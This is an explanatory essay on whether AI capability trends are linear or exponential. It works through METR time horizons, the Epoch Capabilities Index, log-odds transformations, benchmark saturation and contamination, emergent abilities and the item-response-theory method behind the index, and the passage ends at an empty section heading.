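# Whether AI capabilities grow exponentially or linearly, and what benchmark data can show

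## What linear and exponential growth mean for AI progress

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor every year. Researchers describe the progress of AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 in both ways, and they have charts to support both. One chart comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. The other comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it.

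Largely the same models appear on both charts, but one shows linear growth and the other shows exponential growth. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models (models that generate intermediate steps before they answer). METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the best time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has an ECI score of 147 and a time horizon of around 110 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ECI score of 150, which is three points higher, and a time horizon of about 137 minutes, which is about a quarter longer.

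Determining whether AI progress is linear or exponential involves some arithmetic, which can be done with formulas, but it is harder to work out what the numbers represent.

### The growth shapes and their formulas

Write y for the quantity and t for time. Linear growth is

y = a + b·t

where a is the starting value and b the amount gained per unit of time. For the best ECI score since September 2024, b is about 14 points a year.

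Exponential growth is

y = a·e^(r·t)

where e is the constant 2.718… and r is the growth rate. The time that y takes to double is always the same. Setting y equal to 2a gives the doubling time, d = ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r, and the curve can then take the more readable form y = a·2^(t/d). Two measurements, y₁ at time t₁ and y₂ at time t₂, are enough for an estimate:

d = (t₂ − t₁)·ln 2 / ln(y₂ / y₁)

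A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles 12/7, or about 1.7, times a year, so it grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* does this conversion for METR's later estimate of about 3.5 months and gets roughly a tenfold increase a year. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so "twice as fast" and "ten times a year instead of three" describe the same change, and a reader who sees only one of them could easily misjudge its size.

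Exponential growth means growing by the same percentage in each equal period, though in ordinary speech "exponential" often just means fast or getting faster. Exponential growth can be slow, as when a quantity doubles once a century. Growth can also speed up without being exponential. The series 10, 20, 40, 70, 110 rises by a larger amount each time (10, 20, 30, then 40), but its growth rate falls from 100% in the first step to 57% in the last.

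Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time shrinks. Two examples are the hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches the date t₀, and the double exponential, y = e^(a + b·e^(c·t)), in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits both to METR's time-horizon data. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any curve, so the fit it labels "exponential" is a double exponential in minutes, and the fit it labels "linear" is an ordinary exponential.

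The logistic curve is S-shaped:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k·(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and m is the midpoint, where y has reached half of L. The curve is steepest at this point, its inflection point, and flattens afterwards. Its relative growth rate is k·(1 − y/L), which is 99% of the rate of a pure exponential when y is at 1% of the ceiling, 90% at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% at the midpoint. Data from the early part alone will therefore look very close to exponential and give little indication of where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

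### Logarithmic axes

The series 10, 20, 40, 80 rises by 10, then 20, then 40, so it curves upward on an ordinary chart. Its base-10 logarithms are about 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9, which rise by about 0.3 each time. In general, taking natural logarithms of the exponential formula gives ln y = ln a + r·t, a straight line with slope r.

A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal multiples, so going from one minute to two takes up as much height as going from eight hours to sixteen. On this axis, exponential growth is a straight line, superexponential growth curves upward, and linear growth rises but gradually flattens.

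This is why people can describe the same finding in ways that sound contradictory. An article in The Indian Express introduces METR's chart as the latest in a series of exponential curves, after the one behind Moore's law (the long-running doubling of the number of components on a chip). Later in the article, Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, recalls her surprise at "such a straight line". Both descriptions are accurate, because an exponential curve becomes a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis.

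A logarithmic chart also separates the level of a trend from its pace. If every time horizon were too high by the same factor, the line would sit higher, but its slope, and so the doubling time, would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, found a similar pattern. A plausible systematic error in the human completion times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grew with task length would tilt the line and so change the doubling time.

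### Benchmarks, the frontier and saturation

Nearly all of these measurements begin with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage solved. A percentage cannot exceed 100, so such a score cannot keep rising linearly for long, let alone exponentially. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Flat scores on a saturated benchmark are weak evidence that the models have stopped improving.

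Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but the measure still saturates when the supply of long tasks runs out. METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Charts of AI progress usually show only frontier models, meaning those that had the best score on a measure when they were released. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 161.6 on the ECI but is not on the frontier, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 a month earlier. A frontier defined this way can never fall, so a stall in progress appears only as small steps or long gaps between records.

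A record-holder's lead can also be smaller than the measurement error. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro extended the frontier with a score of 150.3 (90% confidence interval 148.9 to 152.5), against GPT-5's 150.0. A single step on a frontier chart is therefore weak evidence, and the trend has to be estimated from many steps.

### What a scale must have before "twice" or "faster" has a meaning

Suppose someone knows only that Monday was cold, Tuesday mild and Wednesday hot. These labels form an ordinal scale, which ranks the days by temperature but doesn't measure the differences between them.

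Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts. The rise from 10 to 20 °C equals the rise from 20 to 30 °C, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero of each scale is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50.

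"Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 10°C and 20°C are about 283 and 293, so the warmer temperature is 3.5% higher.

The claim that an AI model is twice as capable as its predecessor therefore requires a ratio scale of capability. The ECI is not a ratio scale, because its zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the index at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 scores 15% higher. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the gaps between models would be the same, but GPT-5 would score 67% higher. An ECI score therefore has no meaningful doubling time. It can still be tested for upward curvature, and Epoch AI's exponential fit, y = a + b·e^(c·t), includes the constant a to allow for the arbitrary zero.

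The claim that progress is speeding up assumes less, but it still requires an interval scale. Epoch AI compares a gain of 14 points a year for reasoning models with 6 points a year for non-reasoning ones. For this to be a comparison of capability, a point near 155 must represent as much improvement as a point near 125. If the scores only ranked the models, they could be replaced with any numbers that kept the same order. Yearly records of 1, 2 and 3 could then become 1, 2 and 10, and steady progress would seem to speed up.

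Minutes and hours form a ratio scale, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. But to conclude that a model with a two-hour time horizon is twice as capable as a model with a one-hour horizon, we must also assume that capability is proportional to task length. The definition of a time horizon doesn't imply this.

### Three questions inside one dispute

People who argue over whether AI progress is linear or exponential may be disagreeing about any of three things.

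People who disagree about whether AI progress is linear or exponential may have different quantities in mind. Someone who calls it linear based on the ECI and someone who calls it exponential based on time horizons are not disagreeing about the data. Time horizons also follow a roughly straight line when Epoch AI plots them on a logarithmic scale. The two may still disagree about which quantity better represents capability, or something else they care about, such as useful work.

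People may agree on what to measure but disagree about the shape of the curve, and changing the axis won't resolve that disagreement. METR reports that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects a logistic curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling when a logistic is fitted only to its left side. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds that its inflection point has already passed.

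Or they may be asking whether the rate has changed, which is possible with any of these curves. Linear growth can switch to a steeper slope and stay linear, and exponential growth can switch to a shorter doubling time and stay exponential. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts such a change in April 2024 for the ECI, which then grew 90% faster, and in October 2024 for time horizons, which then grew 40% faster.

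Recent changes are the hardest to judge. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI's straight line, fitted to records up to June, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of that range. Bogaart and her co-authors call it notable but add that it is one data point. That seems right, because a single high score could be the start of a steeper line or ordinary scatter.

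The differences between these curves matter partly because the curves diverge over time. The table below shows invented series that all start at 10 and reach about 20 after one period. The logistic series has a ceiling of 1,000, and each doubling in the superexponential series takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Period | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
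| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 39 | 40 | 43 |
| 3 | 40 | 75 | 80 | 104 |
| 6 | 70 | 393 | 640 | about 4,150 |
| 9 | 100 | 838 | 5,120 | about 38 million |

By period 3, the linear series is clearly below the others, but the logistic and exponential series are only 7% apart, and noisy measurements would hardly distinguish them. By period 9, they differ by a factor of six. The superexponential series reaches infinity at period 10, which no real quantity does, so such a curve can describe real growth only for a limited time.

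Forecasts of AI time horizons can differ by years depending on whether growth is linear or exponential. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure. For a successor to manage a task of 2,000 hours, about a year of human work, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 125, or seven doublings. That would take about four years if each doubling took seven months, and about two years if each took 3.5 months. If the horizon instead grew linearly by 16 hours a year, it would take 124 years, and under a logistic curve with a ceiling below 2,000 hours, it would never get there. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to influential forecasts, AI models will be able to do tasks by next year that take humans years. He rejects those forecasts because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI models handling much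 shorter tasks in real research.

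## Percentage scores and benchmark saturation

A benchmark score that starts at 5% and doubles every year reaches 80% after four years and then cannot double again. A score of s percent can double at most log₂(100/s) more times, which is 4.3 times from 5% and once from 50%. An exponential curve can therefore describe a percentage score only for a short stretch, however fast the models improve.

In early 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, published charts of four benchmarks with exponential curves fitted to the scores. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* is a reply to him. On GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI models' work with that of human experts, Mollick's curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% in early March, so it would have passed 100% in late April. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the scores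 ranged from about 12% to 94%, and the curve lay above the scores of all eight latest models.

A percentage score has to flatten near 100%, even if whatever drives it continues at the same pace. The essay is right about the curves, but it is wrong to take the flattening scores alone as evidence that AI models are improving more slowly.

### One steady trend that changes shape

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Taking the natural logarithm gives the log-odds:

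log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of tasks solved. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, so they can rise steadily for as long as the models improve. Suppose they rise by exactly one unit per period, from −4 to 4.

| Period | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points | Score divided by previous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
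| 0 | −4 | 2% | | |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 98% | 3 | 1.0 |

An observer at period 3 sees scores that have multiplied by around 2.5 each period and would reasonably call the growth exponential. Between periods 2 and 6, a straight line rising about 19 points per period fits fairly well. An observer who starts at period 6 sees gains of 7 and then 3 points and may conclude that progress has stalled, although the underlying rate was the same throughout.

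If log-odds rise by k per period, the score rises at a rate of k·p·(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. With k = 1, that is 25 points per period at a score of 50%, 9 points at 90% and 2 points at 98%. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), a study of the returns to computation, derives the same rule for scores that grow with the logarithm of time. It also fits a logistic curve and a straight line to early results and uses each to predict later ones. The logistic curve predicted better in eight of ten task categories, but its average error was only slightly lower, at 2.50 points compared with 2.83 for the straight line.

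A model that improves from 98% to 99% gains one percentage point but fails half as often. Its odds of a correct answer roughly double, as they would if it went from 50% to 67%.

### What the conversion assumes

Forecasters often use log-odds without naming them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the best scores on a benchmark, which amounts to fitting a straight line to their log-odds. This approach has some empirical support, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that scores tend to follow a rough S-shape over time and with more training computation.

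Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) ran a larger test in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some, and tried to predict them from the rest. They tested seven ways of transforming the scores, each with twelve prediction methods. Log-odds was among the most accurate transformations, with a typical error of 4.6 points.

This is good evidence that log-odds are practical, but weaker evidence that they form an interval scale. Another transformation replaced each score with the model's rank on that benchmark, which discarded the distances between models. With the same prediction method, its typical error was 4.66 points, almost identical to that of log-odds. If ranks predict about as well as log-odds, the success of log-odds is weak evidence about those distances.

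The pace in log-odds also depends on the benchmark. If all its questions are about equally hard, models pass from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a short time. A benchmark with a wide mix of difficulty takes longer, even if the same models improve at the same rate. Log-odds remove the distortion that the ceiling causes, but a slope of one unit a year on one benchmark need not equal a slope of one unit a year on another. (Putting benchmarks on one scale requires further assumptions.)

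### Guessing floors and faulty questions

The formula above assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but many benchmarks have a narrower range. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics, a model can score 25% by guessing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

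With a floor g and a ceiling c, a score s can be rescaled before the conversion:

p = (s − g) / (c − g)

The next table applies this to the MMLU scores that Lee gives, with g = 25% and c = 93.5%.

| Model | Year | Score | Log-odds, uncorrected | Log-odds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 32.4% | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
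| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The correction roughly doubles the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, from 0.4 units to 0.8. Progress still slows, from about one unit a year between 2020 and 2023 to only 0.4 a year afterwards. But the later figure depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 would be 1.2 units with a ceiling of 92% and 0.6 with a ceiling of 95%. Nobody knows the true ceiling to within a point or two, so we can't determine from MMLU how fast models improved after GPT-4. Lee's series also leaves out the reasoning models, and AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

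SWE-bench Verified has a more serious version of the problem. Its 500 tasks come from public Python projects, and a model solves one only if its code change passes every test. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks and keeping those that seemed sound. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the slow progress was due to the models or to the tasks still unsolved.

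OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it uses another name. Other tests check for features that the description doesn't request.

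That comes to about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would be a gain of about 1.2 in log-odds instead of 0.35. The apparent slowdown could then have been fast progress towards a maximum below 100%.

The ceiling isn't fixed either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently with the help of material it had seen in training. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. This is contamination, meaning that the training data included test material or its answers. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how large each effect is. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, which seems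 the only sensible response.

### Short tests and extreme scores

Log-odds magnify small differences near 0% and 100%, which is useful if the differences are real and harmful if they are noise. The approximate standard error of a log-odds estimate is

1 / √(n·p·(1 − p))

where n is the number of questions. On a test of 48 questions, this is 0.3 for a model that solves half of them and 1.0 for a model that solves only one. Solving a second question would raise that weaker model by 0.7 units, as much as going from 50% to 67%.

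A score of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so analysts have to adjust it. *ProactBench* (2026) adds half a success and half a failure to every result:

log-odds = ln((k + 0.5) / (n − k + 0.5))

where k is the number of successes. A model that solves none of 48 tasks then gets −4.6, and one that solves none of 1,000 gets −7.6. The difference between them comes entirely from the length of the test, so a trend line shouldn't start or end on such a score.

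Differences in testing conditions cause a similar problem. Running the same model on the same prompts twice can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and a different harness (the software that presents the tasks and collects the answers) can move it by more than 5, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos note. A five-point shift equals 0.2 units of log-odds between 50% and 55% but about 1 unit between 92% and 97%, so a change of harness near the ceiling can look like a generation of progress.

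### How quickly hard benchmarks fill up

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, and Epoch AI kept 48 of them private for testing. Tier 4 scores rose from almost zero to near the ceiling in under a year.

| Date | Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Original | 2% |
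| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | about 88% |

Testing conditions changed between these five scores, so a line drawn through them would not show changes in capability alone. The notes to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* record that Grok 4 ran into network and server errors on 8 of the 48 problems, most of which probably counted as failures. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write), because models kept hitting the old limit. In January 2026 it corrected the grading of one problem and the wording of another, and changed several models' scores. Chance also affects the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two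 runs, but not the same six.

The largest break came in mid-2026. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The new version, released on 12 June, corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied (2026) reports that all scores rose while the models' ranking stayed similar.

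Correcting the faulty problems could by itself have raised scores considerably. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* announced a record of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which corresponds to 18 of 48 problems. If the model had failed all 19 faulty problems and could solve all 12 corrected ones, it would score 30 out of 41 on the new private set, or 73%, without having improved at all. This is an upper limit, and the true figure is probably lower. Still, the rise from 38% in March to 88% in June can't be read as three months' progress. Measuring progress between the two versions requires scores for the same models on both.

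SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, saturated nearly as fast. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many subjects, is saturating more slowly. Lee reports that the best model score was 13.4% when the benchmark was released in early 2025 and 44.7% in April 2026.

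Scores on different benchmarks also start to rise at different times. In 2025 AI models could often complete programming tasks that take a person 50 minutes, yet they failed almost all the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which people can often solve in a few minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* makes this comparison and also explains that no single benchmark gives a long trend line, because developers replace each saturated benchmark with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

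### Saturation across many benchmarks

Individual histories could be unrepresentative, since people write about the benchmarks that fell fastest. Two studies look at larger collections.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) lists 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models. At least one model had scored 80% or more on 27 of them. The other 25 included 15 from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from before 2023. This matches the common picture of saturation, in which old tests are solved and new ones are open, but some of the pattern comes from how developers choose benchmarks. They adopt new ones when their models can't yet solve them, and drop old ones once scores are high.

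Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a different definition. They selected 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly from developers' reports and highly cited papers, and tested whether each could still separate the five best models. Their index is

S = exp(−(Δ / SE)²)

where Δ is the gap between the first and fifth model and SE is the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. On this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (0.7 or more), and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old. That difference was not statistically significant on its own, although age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors in a joint analysis.

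The index has two peculiarities. First, five models that all scored around 20% would count as saturating a benchmark, though they had solved little of it. Second, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root when they compute the standard error, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88.5% on a test of 10,000 questions, their rule treats it as 100 questions and gives an index of 0.89, while the full 10,000 would give an index of practically zero. In their own check, using the full number of questions barely changes the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% stay in the same saturation category. The finding that larger tests last longer therefore seems more secure than the headline finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

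### Scoring rules and sudden jumps

A benchmark's scoring rule can also change the shape of the curve long before scores approach the maximum. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model must get every step right, and errors are independent. If the chance of getting one step right is q, the chance of completing the task is q²⁰. As q rises from 75% to 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, the task score rises from 0.3% to 1.2%, 3.9%, 12% and 36%. Linear progress on the steps therefore looks roughly exponential on the whole task. On a small test, the first scores would probably all be zero, then jump suddenly.

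Scoring rules were central to a debate about "emergent" abilities, which seemed to appear abruptly and unpredictably once language models reached a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules created the jumps. They gave models of the GPT-3 family arithmetic problems and scored the same answers in two ways. Ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when the whole answer had to be right, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong digits instead. With many more test problems, even the all-or-nothing score showed that the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, involved either exact matching or a multiple-choice rule that gives no partial credit.

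Later work narrowed the claim without overturning it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar test at many points in their training. It measured both accuracy and the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which changes continuously. Both began to improve only after the model's general prediction error fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point and found that their scores on an addition task fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training.

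The statistics are also disputed. Schaeffer and his co-authors screened for emergence with a score that compares the total gain with the typical step between models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump. It also lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where the jump still appears under a different scoring rule.

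So some jumps are real, at least for single skills and in small models. But most trend charts show averages over many questions for different models in order of release, and the scoring rule is still an obvious possible cause when those averages rise suddenly. Partial credit would help check this, but it isn't necessarily the better measure. A programmer who wants a working fix gains little from code that passes 19 of 20 tests if she can't repair the rest herself, so the model becomes useful to her when the all-or-nothing score jumps.

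## Combining many benchmarks into one index

A benchmark can't show which of two models is better if both score near 0% or near 100% on it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, and the much later o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a language test from 2019. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method, and Epoch AI uses it for the ECI.

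Schools face the same problem when two students sit different exams. Their marks aren't directly comparable, but the results of other students who sat both exams show how much harder one was than the other. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, uses only the results of many students on many questions to estimate the students' abilities and the questions' difficulty together.

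### The formula

In the ECI, AI models take the place of the students and whole benchmarks take the place of the questions. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

where m is an AI model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, known in IRT as its discrimination. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

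Taking the log-odds of both sides gives

log-odds = α_b·(C_m − D_b)

so a steady rise in capability produces a steady rise in log-odds on every benchmark, but at a different pace on each. The slope accounts for that difference. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates it with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. They are WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

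| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 on the index more sharply than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. Models at 170 and 180 would both score above 99% on ARC-AGI, but about 88% and 94% on WeirdML.

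### A worked example

Suppose two models, A and B, take an easy and a hard benchmark, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The table gives their scores, with rounded log-odds in brackets.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% (2) | 12% (−2) |
| B | 98% (4) | 50% (0) |

Only differences matter, so we can set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0. A's capability is then 2, and since A's log-odds on the hard benchmark are −2, that benchmark's difficulty must be 4. B's score on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of 4, so its 50% on the hard benchmark also puts that benchmark's difficulty at 4. Both benchmarks place B two units above A.

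A model Z that took only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, a log-odds of 1, would have a capability of 5, three units above A. We could still compare Z with A if A had taken only the easy benchmark, because B's scores on both benchmarks show how far apart they are. If no model had taken both, the scores would fit equally well whether the hard benchmark was four units above the easy one or forty.

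In practice the slopes are unknown too. If we also had to estimate the hard benchmark's slope, the four scores of A and B would determine the four unknowns exactly (two capabilities, one difficulty and one slope), leaving no extra score to check whether the formula was right.

### Estimating everything together

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only 19% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. The fit has 253 unknowns, so there are about five scores for each. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

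On its own, this procedure can produce absurd values. If every model scored 0% on a new benchmark, a difficulty of 100 would fit slightly better than 10, and 1,000 better still. The researchers therefore used regularization, which adds a penalty for large values. The penalty keeps the estimates moderate, but it also partly determines them where data are scarce. The researchers also excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

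The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. The researchers set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65. The ECI sets these two models at 130 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points.

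Epoch AI has since switched the ECI to a Bayesian fit, which starts from broad assumptions about plausible values and returns a range for each model instead of a single best estimate. These assumptions replace the penalty. The fit also allows for more noise in some benchmarks than in others, and for less noise in scores near 0% or 100%. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Because the fit estimates all the values together, new results can change an old model's ECI score even if nobody has tested that model again.

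The two reference models' scores have no uncertainty because they are fixed. Uncertainty about other models' scores generally grows with their distance from these two. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, with a 90% interval about 2 points wide, while Meta's LLaMA-7B, from 2023, scores 96, with an interval about 18 points wide.

### Tests of the method

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ranks GPT-5 above o3 and o3 above GPT-4o. This order looks sensible, but that is weak evidence for the index, since people form their opinions of AI models partly from benchmark scores. The formula's fit to the scores is more informative. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average (R² = 0.81), although it had been fitted to those same results.

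The researchers compared the index with an outside measure, METR's time horizons. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, and used the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. They also refitted the index 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out. Across these refits, the frontier's average pace had a median of 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

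Developers might also train their models to do well on the benchmarks they advertise. To check this, the researchers compared nine recent benchmarks for which a major developer had published a score with ten for which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or roughly 3 ECI points. Randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced differences about as large, so this is not good evidence of such training. But with so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

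The most useful test for the linear-or-exponential question used simulated data, because nobody knows the true capabilities of real models. The researchers simulated models whose capabilities rose steadily and then suddenly began to rise faster, while benchmark difficulties kept rising at the old pace. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and each model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for frontier models, and checked whether the line became steeper after the bend by more than a set factor.

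With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raised false alarms, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the simulated pace never changed. The rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If an acceleration and a steady trend are equally likely beforehand, and the method never misses an acceleration, a positive result raises the probability of a real one only from 50% to 72%. The researchers recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation, which seems right. On real data, it found that the slope had grown by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just short of the factor of 2 they were looking for.

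The simulated acceleration was also unusually easy to define. The web version of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that a real one might be gradual, with no single start date. The simulation also appears to generate its scores with the same logistic curve used in the fit, so it can't show what would happen if that curve were wrong.

### How the link function sets the distances

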